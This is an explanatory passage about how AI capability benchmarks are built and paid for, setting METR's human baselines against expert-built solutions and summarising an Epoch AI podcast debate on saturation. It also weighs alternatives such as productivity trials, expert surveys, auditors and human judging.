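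Test builders can show that a hard task is possible by having experts build a working solution, instead of timing people on the whole task to get a human baseline. Wu and colleagues did this for PaperBenchX with more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or about 11 hours per task, compared with 64 hours per task for METR's baselines. This saves time but gives no human score for comparison.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks will become more expensive but argued that their value will rise too, because if every other benchmark were saturated, the one that still worked would be extremely valuable. Burnham suggested judging the cost as a share of AI companies' revenue. He noted that some spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI development, and $1 million is 0.01% of $10 billion.

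More money can also speed up part of the work. Twenty specialists could do the 3,200 hours of work in four 40-hour weeks. Adamczewski thinks adding engineers would have sped up MirrorCode. He also guesses that AI makes his own work about twice as fast, though he is very unsure of that figure. Designing the test and choosing good tasks are harder to divide among more people, and Burnham thinks AI systems still lack the taste to choose tasks well.

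The disagreement is partly about what benchmarks are for. Burnham values even a saturated test because it gives firm evidence of what models can do, while the METR staff member wants to show what they can't do, and a full score is useless for that. Epoch AI's argument about costs is a convincing reason to keep building benchmarks, but new ones may still arrive too late for safety decisions.

The METR staff member considers three alternatives. Productivity trials measure AI's effect on real work but take months, often too long for a decision about a new model. Expert surveys are quicker, but outside forecasters may lack important information, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own employees. Independent auditors could examine private company data and publish a summary, but this arrangement is still new, and the public would have to trust the auditors.

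Burnham also suggests using human judging systems that already exist. Google submitted its model's solutions to the International Mathematical Olympiad anonymously, and the judges graded them the same way as the students' work. AI companies could similarly pay scientific reviewers to assess AI-written papers. This would be slower and more expensive than an automatic test, but it could cover work that no program can grade.

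Even a perfect test would eventually stop being reassuring if models kept improving. The METR staff member argues that developers and governments should already be deciding what to do when an accurate test shows that a model is dangerous, or when models improve faster than anyone can measure.
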